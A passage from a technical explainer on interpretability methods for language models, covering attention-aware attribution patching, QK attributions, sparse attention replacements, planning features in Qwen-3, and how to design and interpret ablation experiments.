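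An attribution graph can match the model's output perfectly and still miss B. The graph takes its attention weights from the original run, so the match doesn't test any account of why the weights have those values. Attention heads can be as hard to detect as features. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes a head that helps trigger refusals in one language model but accounts for under 1% of the direct attribution.

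### Correcting for saturated attention

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for effects that attribution patching misses. They were more concerned about misses than about false alarms, because a researcher can rule out a false alarm with one extra run, but a missed component never gets tested.

Their correction for saturated attention, part of a method they call AtP*, computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a head's query, it has four steps:

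1. Run the reference prompt and store the head's queries.
2. Run the original prompt and store its keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the reference query with the original keys to get new attention weights.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

In symbols, with m as the output measure,

estimated change = Σ_k (A_k(new) − A_k(original)) × ∂m/∂A_k

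The same idea works for keys, but changing one key alters the weights of every query that can attend to it. Calculating this directly for all the keys takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues reduced this to the square, so correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

In the example with feature B, one can use zero as the reference and recompute the attention weights without B. The gradient with respect to the weight on X is 4, so the estimates are (0.12 − 0.50) × 4 = −1.52 and (0.50 − 0.9997) × 4 = −2.0. Both are exact because the example is linear after the softmax. The table gives the sizes of the estimated losses, with integrated gradients taken at ten points.

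| Method | B adds 2, tokens tied | B adds 8, X leads by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution with frozen attention | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| Recomputed attention weights | 1.52 | 2.0 |
| Ablation | 1.52 | 2.0 |

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One test used a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, with a prompt about Beijing as the reference. In the 12-billion-parameter model, ordinary attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large effects. Many of these were in heads whose attention changed a lot after patching, which suggests that saturation caused the low ranks. Recomputing the attention weights accounted for most of the improvement on this prompt. The method was only somewhat less effective on an unrelated pair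 of text passages, so it doesn't seem to need closely matched prompts. However, the team tested only a few sets of prompts because measuring the true effects takes so many runs.

The correction applies to queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax. A transcoder feature usually influences a query from several layers away. To score a feature this way, a researcher would have to calculate how it changes the query of each later head, then recompute that head's attention weights. This should take much less compute than a full ablation of each feature, but the work grows with the number of features times the number of heads. Ordinary attribution patching avoids that growth by using one backward pass for all features and heads.

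Kramár and colleagues also address cancellation between direct and indirect effects. In the earlier toy model, feature A has a direct effect of +3.0 and an indirect effect of −2.8. If a gradient overstated the indirect effect by 7%, A's estimated total effect would be almost zero instead of 0.2. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it blocks the layer that contains the cancelling feature, A's score is 3.0. The average overstates A's total effect but keeps A on the shortlist.

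GradDrop needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if it reuses intermediate results. It recovered three neurons with large effects that the ordinary method had ranked far too low. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect paths. Averaging over many prompts reduces the need for GradDrop, because the cancellation is often specific to one prompt.

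No gradient method is guaranteed to find every important component. As a check, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components they haven't tested individually. Comparing the subsets that contain a component with those that don't gives an upper confidence bound on its effect. The check assumes that effects are roughly additive, which is doubtful for components that compensate for each other.

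### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Even a perfect estimate of B's effect would not show what B responds to on token X. Kamath and colleagues' QK attributions are meant to provide this. The method relies on the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the vectors at two positions:

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Each vector is a sum of features, a constant and an error. If feature i has activation a_i and direction v_i, multiplying out the two sums gives

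score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms with the constants and errors

where i runs over the features at the query position and j over those at the key position. Each term belongs to a pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. For example, B's contribution of 2 could come from a single pair. If B has an activation of 4, a feature on token X has an activation of 5, and the product of their directions through W_QK is 0.1, the pair adds 4 × 5 × 0.1 = 2. Removing either feature removes all of it, so there is no natural way to divide the credit between them.

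To use these scores in a graph, one also has to know which heads carry each edge. With transcoders, the exponential number of chains makes this difficult. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, and draw edges only between adjacent layers. A signal can then pass through at most one head per edge. The part of an edge that attention carries is

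Σ_h a_source × a_target × (v_targetᵀ O_h V_h v_source) × A_h

where O_h and V_h are the output and value matrices of head h, and A_h is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The term for each head is its head loading. A researcher can pick an important edge, find the heads with the highest loadings, and then list the feature pairs behind their attention.

With this choice of dictionary, edges that pass through an MLP lose the linearity they have with transcoders, so they may describe only one prompt. The team also tried keeping transcoders and adding features for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors then accumulated from layer to layer and dominated the attributions.

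### What QK attributions found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The earlier type of graph had a strong edge from "Sally" to the answer "Sally", which shows only that the model copied the name. The QK attributions suggest that the relevant heads found it by combining a general preference for names with a more specific match for names of aunts and uncles.

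To test the second part, the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token only where selected heads compute their attention scores, leaving the values those heads copy unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The team had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of all other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

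A French prompt gave a similar result. The model normally answers "grand" (large) when asked for the opposite of "petit" (small). Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict "petit" itself and synonyms such as "faible". The features for "small" were still available to copy, but the model no longer used the heads that turn them into their opposites.

The most relevant case for a Yes–No answer concerns the colour of a banana. The model answers Yes when the prompt gives the colour as yellow, and No when it gives it as red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour and then compares, as they had expected. Similar features on the word "banana" fed into both answers, but different attention heads copied them, so the heads rather than the features distinguished the two cases. Some heads, which the team calls concordance heads,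 attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, while others, called discordance heads, attend to it when the colour doesn't fit.

Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one, only in the queries of these heads, changed the answer from Yes to No. In separate tests, scaling the output of a single one of these heads flipped the answer. The same heads also seem to check simple sums, since they attend differently when the prompt states that 18 + 5 = 23 than when it states that 18 + 6 = 23. On these prompts, ranking features only by what they write would miss the comparison that decides the answer.

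In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the relevant heads attended to tokens with active "correct answer" features. Moving these features from one option to another changed which option the model chose. But the trace of how the model recognised 1945 as correct was incomplete, because the inputs from other tokens ended in error nodes.

QK attributions explain attention scores, but the effect on the answer depends on attention weights. In the example with feature B, adding 2 to X's score is worth 1.52 logits when it brings X level with Y. If Y still led by 8 afterwards, the same 2 units would be worth about 0.001 logits, yet B's attribution would be the same. So a researcher explaining why a head attends to one token may also have to explain why it doesn't attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects.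 Many models rotate their queries and keys according to position, which adds information that isn't in the residual stream. The method can account for this, but the team didn't study the role of position in these examples. Their evidence comes from a few prompts, so it is hard to know how often the method gives a readable explanation.

### Sparse replacements for attention layers

A list of feature pairs for one head can be confusing if the head does several unrelated jobs, or if several heads share one job. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with neurons that respond to many unrelated kinds of text. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence for it with multi-token transcoders, whose features can move information between tokens using a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, they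 usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They describe these results as preliminary. Multi-token transcoders also use the model's own attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns form.

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, learns its own patterns. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train it to reproduce the output of an attention layer from the same input, much as a transcoder reproduces an MLP. Each Lorsa head reads one direction at earlier tokens and writes one direction at the current token. Its activation at position q is

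z_q = Σ_k A_qk (w_v · x_k)

where w_v is the direction it reads. Only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the output. Because each has a single activation and a fixed output direction, DLA applies to a Lorsa head just as it does to a transcoder feature. The formula also shows how much of the activation came from each earlier token.

For Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 Lorsa heads, of which 128 are active at a time. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original attention layer. Groups of 128 heads share the weights that determine which tokens they attend to. The team had hoped to make those computations one-dimensional too, but accuracy fell considerably when they reduced the dimension. The information a Lorsa head copies is therefore much simpler than the computation that determines which tokens it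 attends to.

About a quarter of the learned heads correspond to several original heads, which supports the idea of attention superposition. For example, a Lorsa head in Pythia-160M that predicts repetitions of "you" is split almost equally between two original heads. In automated interpretability tests on that model, Lorsa heads scored higher than sparse autoencoder features in 6 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Scores for both declined in deeper layers.

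Lorsa can also split a computation into parts that would be hard to see in whole heads. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama 3.1 8B bring information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. A DLA ranking at the last token could include these heads, but the features on the token "36" would all score zero.

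OpenMOSS, the group behind Lorsa, introduced complete replacement models in February 2026, according to the release notes of its software library *Llamascopium*. These models combine transcoders for the MLPs with Lorsas for the attention layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can build graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. In these graphs, attention steps are separate nodes rather than part of the edges. Selecting one shows which query features, key features and pairs of the two contribute most to where it attends. A researcher can therefore trace what moved between tokens and why, although so far only for a model much smaller than Gemma 3 27B.

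### Planned words in Qwen-3

A model that chooses a word before writing it has to carry that choice across tokens. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied this in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They require a planning feature to cause the model both to produce a particular word or concept later on (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word (backward planning).

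In one test, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct article is "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". All five models usually chose "a" when it was correct, but only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always chose "a". Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder graphs to find features for the planned word that were already active on "is". Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" in cases they had previously gotten right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had gotten wrong. Amplifying random features did not have this benefit.

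The planned-word features are at the same position as the choice of article, so they can affect it without attention, but the effect still isn't mainly direct. When the researchers held all other features at their original values, setting the planned-word features to zero did less harm than when the other features could change, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Much of their influence passes through later features that promote "a" or "an", so DLA on the difference between the two articles would have been a poor guide to how much the planned-word features matter. They can influence "accountant" itself, which comes after the article, only through attention or through the article the model has just written.

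In rhyming couplets, attention carries effects over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, so that the models being tested couldn't just recall existing poems. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme, or about 80% when matching vowels also counted. For each model, the researchers built graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes. In one couplet, the first line was "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and a model ended the second with "laid".

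In the larger models, the graphs and follow-up interventions suggest the following sequence:

1. Near the end of the second line, features that recognise this position become active.
2. They cause heads to attend back to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features are active.
3. The heads copy features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line.
4. These features promote words that rhyme, and the model writes "laid".

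The second step uses the QK route, with different kinds of features on the query and key sides, and the third uses the OV route. A graph with frozen attention can show the rhyme features being carried forward, but it can't show that the end-of-line features made the heads attend to them. Hanna and Ameisen needed separate interventions to establish that. DLA on the final word would assign zero to every feature at the end of the first line, including the ones that determine the rhyme.

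The researchers also tried to change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line. They multiplied the activations of the original rhyme features by −3 and added features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The largest model then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with its normal success rate of 60%. Because they intervened only on earlier tokens, the whole effect had to pass through attention, either to the rhyming word or to the words leading up to it. The strengths were well outside the normal range, so the experiment shows that these features can control the rhyme but gives only a rough idea of how strongly they normally affect it.

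The intervention also changed the words in the middle of the second line, but the changes didn't lead up to the new rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new sound, the model was about as likely to reach it from its original wording as from the altered wording. The models therefore seem to retrieve the rhyme late in most couplets, without shaping the whole line around it. A few graphs from the larger models did contain features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Adding such features to 100 short story passages often produced the word, and the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase to lead up to it. But few outputs were coherent and also both contained the word and led up to it, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the intervention.

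## Testing necessity by ablation

Attribution scores and graphs predict the effect of removing a feature. Ablation measures that effect by replacing the feature's activation and rerunning the model. The result still depends on the replacement value and on how the rest of the model responds to the change.

### Necessity, contribution and sufficiency

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it largely removes the behaviour, and contributes to the behaviour if ablating it only weakens the behaviour. Many papers call both cases necessity, so readers benefit from checking how much of the behaviour remained. The same definitions apply to a set of features ablated together. To test sufficiency, a researcher instead copies activations into a run that lacks the behaviour and checks whether the behaviour appears.

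Suppose a model outputs Yes when its logit difference is positive, and two features, G and H, each have an activation of 1. The table shows three ways the output could depend on their activations, g and h.

| Arrangement | Logit difference | Both active | Only one active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | −1 + 3 × min(1, g + h) | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Additive | −1 + 2g + 2h | 3 | 1 | −1 |
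| Joint | −1 + 3 × min(g, h) | 2 | −1 | −1 |

In the first arrangement, ablating either G or H alone changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the logit difference by 3 and changes the answer to No. The pair is therefore necessary for a Yes, although neither feature is necessary by itself. Each feature is also sufficient, because patching it alone into a run that has neither produces a Yes. A researcher who ablated features one at a time would discard both. Gradient × activation would also miss them, because the slope is zero while both are active.

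In the additive case, each feature contributes 2 logits, but the model still outputs Yes when that feature alone is ablated. In the joint case, both features are necessary, and neither is sufficient alone.

Testing every pair in a shortlist of 200 features would take 19,900 runs per prompt, and there are far too many larger sets to test. Researchers therefore usually rank the features and ablate them in that order.

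### Changing one feature and nothing else

To move feature i from its current activation z to a target value z*, a researcher adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the layer's output:

new output = MLP(x) + (z* − z) × d_i

The MLP's real output is the sum of the features' contributions, a constant, and the reconstruction error r(x). The added vector changes the term z d_i to z* d_i and leaves the other terms, including r(x), unchanged. Later layers then recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream.

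The alternative is to replace the MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction and set the feature to zero there, which also removes the reconstruction error. Suppose the logit difference is 2.0 in the original model, 1.4 with the reconstruction, and 1.1 with the feature also set to zero. Removing the error accounts for 0.6 of the total drop, and zeroing the feature accounts for the other 0.3.

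Keeping the error r(x) can make the test underestimate how much the model depends on a concept. If the dictionary captures only part of what the MLP computes about the concept, the rest stays in r(x) and is not ablated. The test still correctly measures how much the model depends on the dictionary's feature.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds the vector after Gemma normalises the MLP's output, so the normalisation can't rescale the change. For a set of features that spans several layers, z has to be the activation in the altered run. Suppose the activation of a feature in layer 50 is 20 in the original run but rises to 30 after an ablation in layer 45. Setting it to 5 requires a change of −25. Using the original activation would give a change of −15 and leave it at 15.

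### What replaces the activation

The target value z* determines what the experiment measures. The table uses a hypothetical feature that lowers the logit difference by 0.05 per unit of activation. Its activation is 40 in a control run and 10 in the test run, where the researcher has made some change to the model.

| Baseline | Target value | Change in logit difference | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
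| Zero | 0 | +0.50 | The effect of the feature being active at all |
| Mean over reference prompts | 25 | −0.75 | The effect of its departure from the average |
| Resampled from another prompt | 18 | −0.40 | The effect of its value here compared with one other prompt |
| Control run | 40 | −1.50 | The effect of the difference between the two runs |

Zero ablation correctly shows that the feature pushes towards No, and control-run ablation correctly shows that the feature's reduced activity pushes towards Yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses the control-run baseline because it studies how an injected vector changes the answer. Its gate features are less active after an injection that the model detects, so "ablating" them to their control-run values increases their activity.

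*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds another baseline. The replacement constant starts as the mean at each token position and is then adjusted to minimise the damage the replacement causes, so any remaining damage can't be due to a poor choice of constant.

Resampling avoids the artificial values that averaging can produce, but the result depends on which prompts supply the replacements. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) copied activations between randomly paired prompts about objects that change places. Four random pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components out of 42, and only 14 were significant in all four. Most of the unstable components were single attention heads with tiny effects.

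Zero is an ordinary value for a sparse feature, which is inactive on most tokens, but attention heads and whole MLPs do not normally output exactly zero. For a rare feature, the mean may be a less natural replacement than zero. A feature with an activation of 50 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.5, which could be below its JumpReLU threshold and so a value it never takes.

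An informal experiment from 2026 shows how much the choice of baseline can affect an ablation result. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find out which attention head drives the feature, the experimenter ablated each head in the layer on 2,000 sequences containing a repeated token. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing that output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. With mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the activation by more than about 14%.

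The experimenter concluded that the apparent link between one head and one feature disappears under mean ablation. However, the head may still affect the feature, because the mean came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If the head writes a similar "this is a repeat" signal on every sequence, the mean includes that signal and mean ablation leaves it in place. A mean taken over ordinary text would distinguish this possibility from an artefact of zero ablation. For another feature and another head, zero and mean ablation both gave a drop of about 30%.

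Comparisons of zero-ablation and mean-ablation on whole tasks have found smaller differences. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zero-ablating five selected heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6%, and mean-ablating them lowered it by 36.3%. On arithmetic, the drops were 60.2% and 55.4%. Both differences between the methods are within the variation between samples of test questions.

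*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that the choice of baseline made a clearer difference when everything outside a circuit was ablated. With zero ablation, the circuit needed more components to keep its performance, presumably because zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that matter. The baseline therefore seems to matter more for measuring a circuit's size or identifying what causes one feature's activity than for measuring the broad effect of a few important heads.

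### Cumulative ablation curves

A cumulative ablation curve shows how a behaviour changes as a researcher ablates the first feature in a ranking, then the first five, and so on. If a few features carry the effect, the curve drops early and levels off. A steady decline suggests that many features contribute a little. For the interchangeable pair G and H, the curve stays flat after the first ablation and drops sharply after the second.

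The effect measured at each step depends on the features already removed. Whichever of G and H is ablated second looks responsible for the whole effect. The curve is therefore more direct evidence about sets of features than about the feature removed at a particular step.

The Gemma 2 2B experiment also varied the number of ablated features. Before ablation, the model predicted the repeated token correctly in about 58% of cases. Ablating the top 5, 10, 25 and 50 autoencoder features lowered this by 2.6, 4.7, 8.9 and 10.1 percentage points, respectively, while ablating random sets of 50 features lowered it by less than one point. The selected features therefore contribute to the prediction, but the model keeps most of its accuracy without them.

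*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a curve to compare Qwen-3 models of different sizes in a system that stores facts about a user. The model extracts facts from a conversation in the Write step, decides whether to add, update or delete entries in the Manage step, and answers a question from the stored facts in the Read step. The team traced transcoder features for each step, set the top k to zero, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the model's top token than ablating random features did. The table gives this difference for the Write step.

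| Model | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.544 | 0.697 | 0.729 | 0.702 | 0.721 |
| 8 billion | 0.131 | 0.224 | 0.260 | 0.297 | 0.358 |
| 14 billion | 0.287 | 0.351 | 0.383 | 0.426 | 0.410 |

When ten features are ablated, the smallest of these models appears three times as dependent on its circuit as the 8-billion-parameter model, and when a hundred are ablated, twice as dependent. Mao and colleagues infer that larger models spread the computation over more features, and the rising curves support this. But about three-quarters of the difference between these two models remains at a hundred features, and the curves can't show whether this remaining difference is due to features further down the list or to later layers that compensate for the ablation.

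### Controls for a set of features

Removing enough of a model will damage almost any behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore define necessity relative to a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / accuracy without ablation

If a model scores 90% normally, 70% with the random set ablated and 25% with the circuit ablated, the necessity is 0.5. Comparing only with the unablated model would attribute the whole 65-point drop to the circuit, including the 20 points that ablating a random set also causes.

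A random set with the same number of features is a poor control when features are sparse. In the widest transcoders for Gemma 3 27B, a random set of 200 features would contain fewer than 0.1 active features on a typical token. Ablating it would almost always do nothing, so nearly any selected set would look important by comparison. Mao and colleagues draw their random features from those active in the same layers and at the same token position. Even then, the selected features may be much more strongly active and write much larger vectors, so a stricter control also matches the size of what the ablation removes.

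Mazaheri's study includes such a control. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B a passage and a table that assigned a symbol to each of four languages, and asked for the symbol of the passage's language. The prompt never stated that language, so it was a latent variable. Mazaheri then copied in the residual stream at layer 39 from a prompt with a passage in another language. The model often chose the symbol that the original prompt's table assigned to that other language, so it had applied the table to the copied value.

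Next, Mazaheri removed the direction for the other language from the copied vector. This lowered the rate of such answers by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the prompts were paired. Removing a random direction, scaled to take away the same amount of the vector's length, changed the rate by at most about one point. The scaling is essential because a random direction in a 5,120-dimensional space typically accounts for only about 1.4% of a vector's length, so removing it without scaling would hardly change anything.

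As a further control, removing the direction for another language raised or lowered the result by less than two points on average. Together, the controls make it unlikely that removing just any large component or language direction would have caused the same drop. However, removing the tested direction left at least half of the effect, so that direction contributes to the effect but is not necessary for it.

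Features at the opposite end of a DLA ranking are a natural control because they are also active and have large attributions to the answer, but of the opposite sign. A null result for them, like the one *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports for its Yes features, counts against the idea that ablating any 200 features with large attributions would disrupt the answer. However, if ablation sets each feature to its value in a control run, the two ends may differ in how much their activations change. Ablating a feature that is equally active in both runs has no effect, whatever the feature contributes to the answer.

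Another control measures how the ablation affects an unrelated behaviour. If ablating a set harms every task, the set may have a general function that all of them need. Li and Subramani tested this with six tasks, including arithmetic and science questions, in five models. Circuits of attention heads and MLPs usually passed the comparison with random sets. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did on average. With a second method of selecting circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many of the same MLPs.

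Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. Autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B gave a similar result, so the lack of specificity may be a problem mainly for large components. However, with the first selection method, neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of only 3.9% of the circuit for a single prompt, and the share was only slightly higher for features. A set chosen from averages over many prompts may therefore leave out most of what the model uses on any one prompt.

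Mazaheri found a selective effect when replacing the residual stream at layer 39 with an average over other prompts. Accuracy at naming the passage's language fell from 98% to 38%, while accuracy on a question that didn't require knowing the language rose by 8 points. Zero-ablating the MLP in the same layer lowered accuracy on that question by 22 points and left the language tasks unchanged, so the question was not simply too easy for an ablation to affect.

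The same study tested sufficiency. Copying all 14 attention and MLP outputs from layers 36 to 42 moved the answer towards the other language by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 42.5 points for copying the residual stream at layer 42, so these outputs weren't sufficient on their own. A failed sufficiency test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because outputs copied together can be inconsistent with the rest of the run.

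### Fifteen name features in GPT-2

*From Correlation to Cause* clearly shows the difference between necessity and contribution. Before testing its features, the study defined three possible outcomes: ablation could eliminate the model's preference for the right name (necessity), reduce it (contribution), or leave it unchanged (correlation).

The study used GPT-2 small and prompts of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. It trained an autoencoder on layer 9, ranked features by how much more active they were when a name was the answer than when it was the repeated name, and then ablated the top features together.

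| Features ablated | Average logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Without the 15 features, the right name was still about 28 times as likely as the wrong one on average, down from 41 times. The features therefore contributed but weren't necessary. Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of this effect, because accuracy hardly changes while the right name remains much more likely than the wrong one.

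*From Correlation to Cause* concludes that the model has redundant pathways. It may have them, but this ablation doesn't establish that. The ablation removed about 0.4 logits from a lead of 3.7, and the rest could come from other components that made the same contribution as before. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, as with G and H, would be evidence of redundancy.

Ablating the set of 15 features is also a weaker test than the set's size suggests. Each feature matters almost only for its own name, so on any one prompt the ablation may remove little more than one relevant feature. About 87 features are active on a typical prompt, and the 15 selected features explain only 31% of the variation in the layer's activations, compared with 99.7% for the full autoencoder.

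The more selective features tended to have smaller effects. The feature for "Sid" was over 300 times as active when Sid was the answer, and ablating it caused a drop of 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" was only 19 times as active when Jane was the answer, but ablating it caused a drop of 1.16 logits. The correlation between selectivity and effect size was −0.56, but with only ten features this could still be chance (p ≈ 0.09). The results do show that extreme selectivity doesn't guarantee a large effect.

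The effects also depended on wording. When the study changed the prompts to the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a book to", the features remained nearly as active, but the average effect of ablating a feature on prompts where its name was the answer fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. A finding that a feature is necessary or contributes therefore applies to the tested prompts, and can't be extended to new prompts just because the feature is still active on them.

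### Self-repair

Sometimes an ablation has little effect because later layers compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. The paper also found late MLPs that lower the logit of the most likely token. If an ablation reduces that logit and such an MLP then lowers it by a smaller amount, part of the loss is recovered.

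In self-repair, later components compensate for a component only after it is ablated, whereas in the erasure described earlier, later heads remove a component's output during a normal run. Suppose feature G adds 2 logits for Yes and also keeps a later feature, K, inactive. If a researcher ablates G, K becomes active and adds 1.6 logits, so the total effect of G is only 0.4 logits. K has a DLA score of zero in the original run, so the researcher could not find the backup by inspecting that run's scores.

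*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation by comparing the change in the logit with the change in the ablated head's own direct effect:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For G, this is −0.4 − (−2) = 1.6. The study replaced the outputs of individual heads in Pythia-1B with outputs from other text, using a million tokens. To avoid measuring noise, it averaged each head's result over the 2% of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. For many heads in later layers, the model partly compensated for the replacement, by varying amounts.

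Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer in this model comes after them. The final normalisation is the only remaining explanation, so part of what looks like a backup can come from a change in the normalisation denominator, which DLA holds fixed.

Whether self-repair makes an ablation misleading depends on what the ablation is meant to test. G isn't necessary for the answer, since the model still outputs Yes without it. But G did contribute to the original answer, supplying 2 logits while K supplied none. When ablation is used to check a DLA ranking, missing this contribution is the false negative that matters. A researcher can look for it by comparing the total effect with the direct effect, then seeing which later features changed most after the ablation. Ablating G while holding K at its original value of zero would lower the logit difference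 by the full 2 logits.

These studies ablated heads and layers. A single transcoder feature usually writes much less to the residual stream than a head or layer does, so it is unclear how often removing one feature triggers a comparable response. Ablating 200 features is closer in size to the interventions they tested.

### Ablations outside the normal range

A large ablation can also damage a behaviour that the ablated features don't normally support. Later layers receive a vector unlike those in training, and features with thresholds may switch on or off in combinations that ordinary text never produces. In the earlier threshold example, ablating a feature switches on a later one that it had suppressed. If the later feature disturbs the answer, the ablated feature looks necessary, even though its only role was to suppress an unrelated feature.

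This can happen after a single ablation, but ablating a set of features makes it more likely because the changes add up. Results from Mao and colleagues give some idea of how erratic a model can become. They scaled the features for writing and reading memories in the 4-billion-parameter model and measured how many facts the whole system recalled. Recall was 83.8% normally and 79.4% with the features set to zero. It fell to 21.8% when they multiplied the activations by five, but was 86.6% when they multiplied them by ten. Scaling random features changed recall by less than one percentage point.

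A partial ablation can help distinguish a feature's normal contribution from this kind of disruption. If halving the feature's activation produces about half of the effect, the response is at least roughly proportional over that range. If the effect appears only when the activation falls well below any value seen on similar prompts, it may come from the unusual state. Repeating the test with a different baseline and checking an unrelated task also help distinguish the two.

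### Testing with attention frozen

An ablation measures a total effect only if the model recomputes everything after the altered layer. In their main tests, Mao and colleagues didn't recompute attention patterns. They froze them both when building the attribution graphs they used to choose features and when ablating those features. Heads could still copy altered content from one token to another, but they couldn't change where they attended.

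In the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, ablating the ten Manage features had an effect 0.259 larger than ablating random features. For Write and Read, the gaps were only 0.004 and 0.012, neither distinguishable from zero. Both gaps were large in the 4-billion-parameter model. Mao and colleagues conclude that circuits for deciding what to do with a memory become detectable at a smaller model size than circuits for its content. A smaller replication on two Gemma 3 models gave the same order.

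But the test can't detect a feature that works by directing attention, like feature B in the earlier attention example. The graph shows no influence for B, so the researcher is unlikely to select it. If the researcher ablates it anyway with attention frozen, the measured effect is also zero, because the test leaves out the same path as the graph.

This matters for the Write and Read results, because extracting a fact plausibly depends on attending to the right words. The smallest model still recalled 54% of the facts, so it must have some way of finding them. Mao and colleagues explicitly limit "no detectable signal" to the MLP pathway. Their finding holds for that pathway, but it is weak evidence that the smallest model lacks circuits for content, because the relevant computation could depend on where heads attend or be spread over more than ten features.

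The positive results are more informative, since they show that the selected features can affect the output through the paths left open. They may still overstate or understate the total effect, because attention heads could offset the ablation's effect or add to it when attention is recomputed. Running each ablation twice, once with attention frozen and once with it recomputed, would measure the difference. For feature B, the two runs would give changes of 0 and −1.52. The second run takes only one more forward pass, but it can't identify features that the graph failed to select.

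### Necessary components that don't transfer a computation

An ablation that passes all of these checks shows that the model needs the component, but not what information the component carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether attention heads that seem to select a computation can transfer it to another prompt. The study used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparisons and calculations with dates or times.

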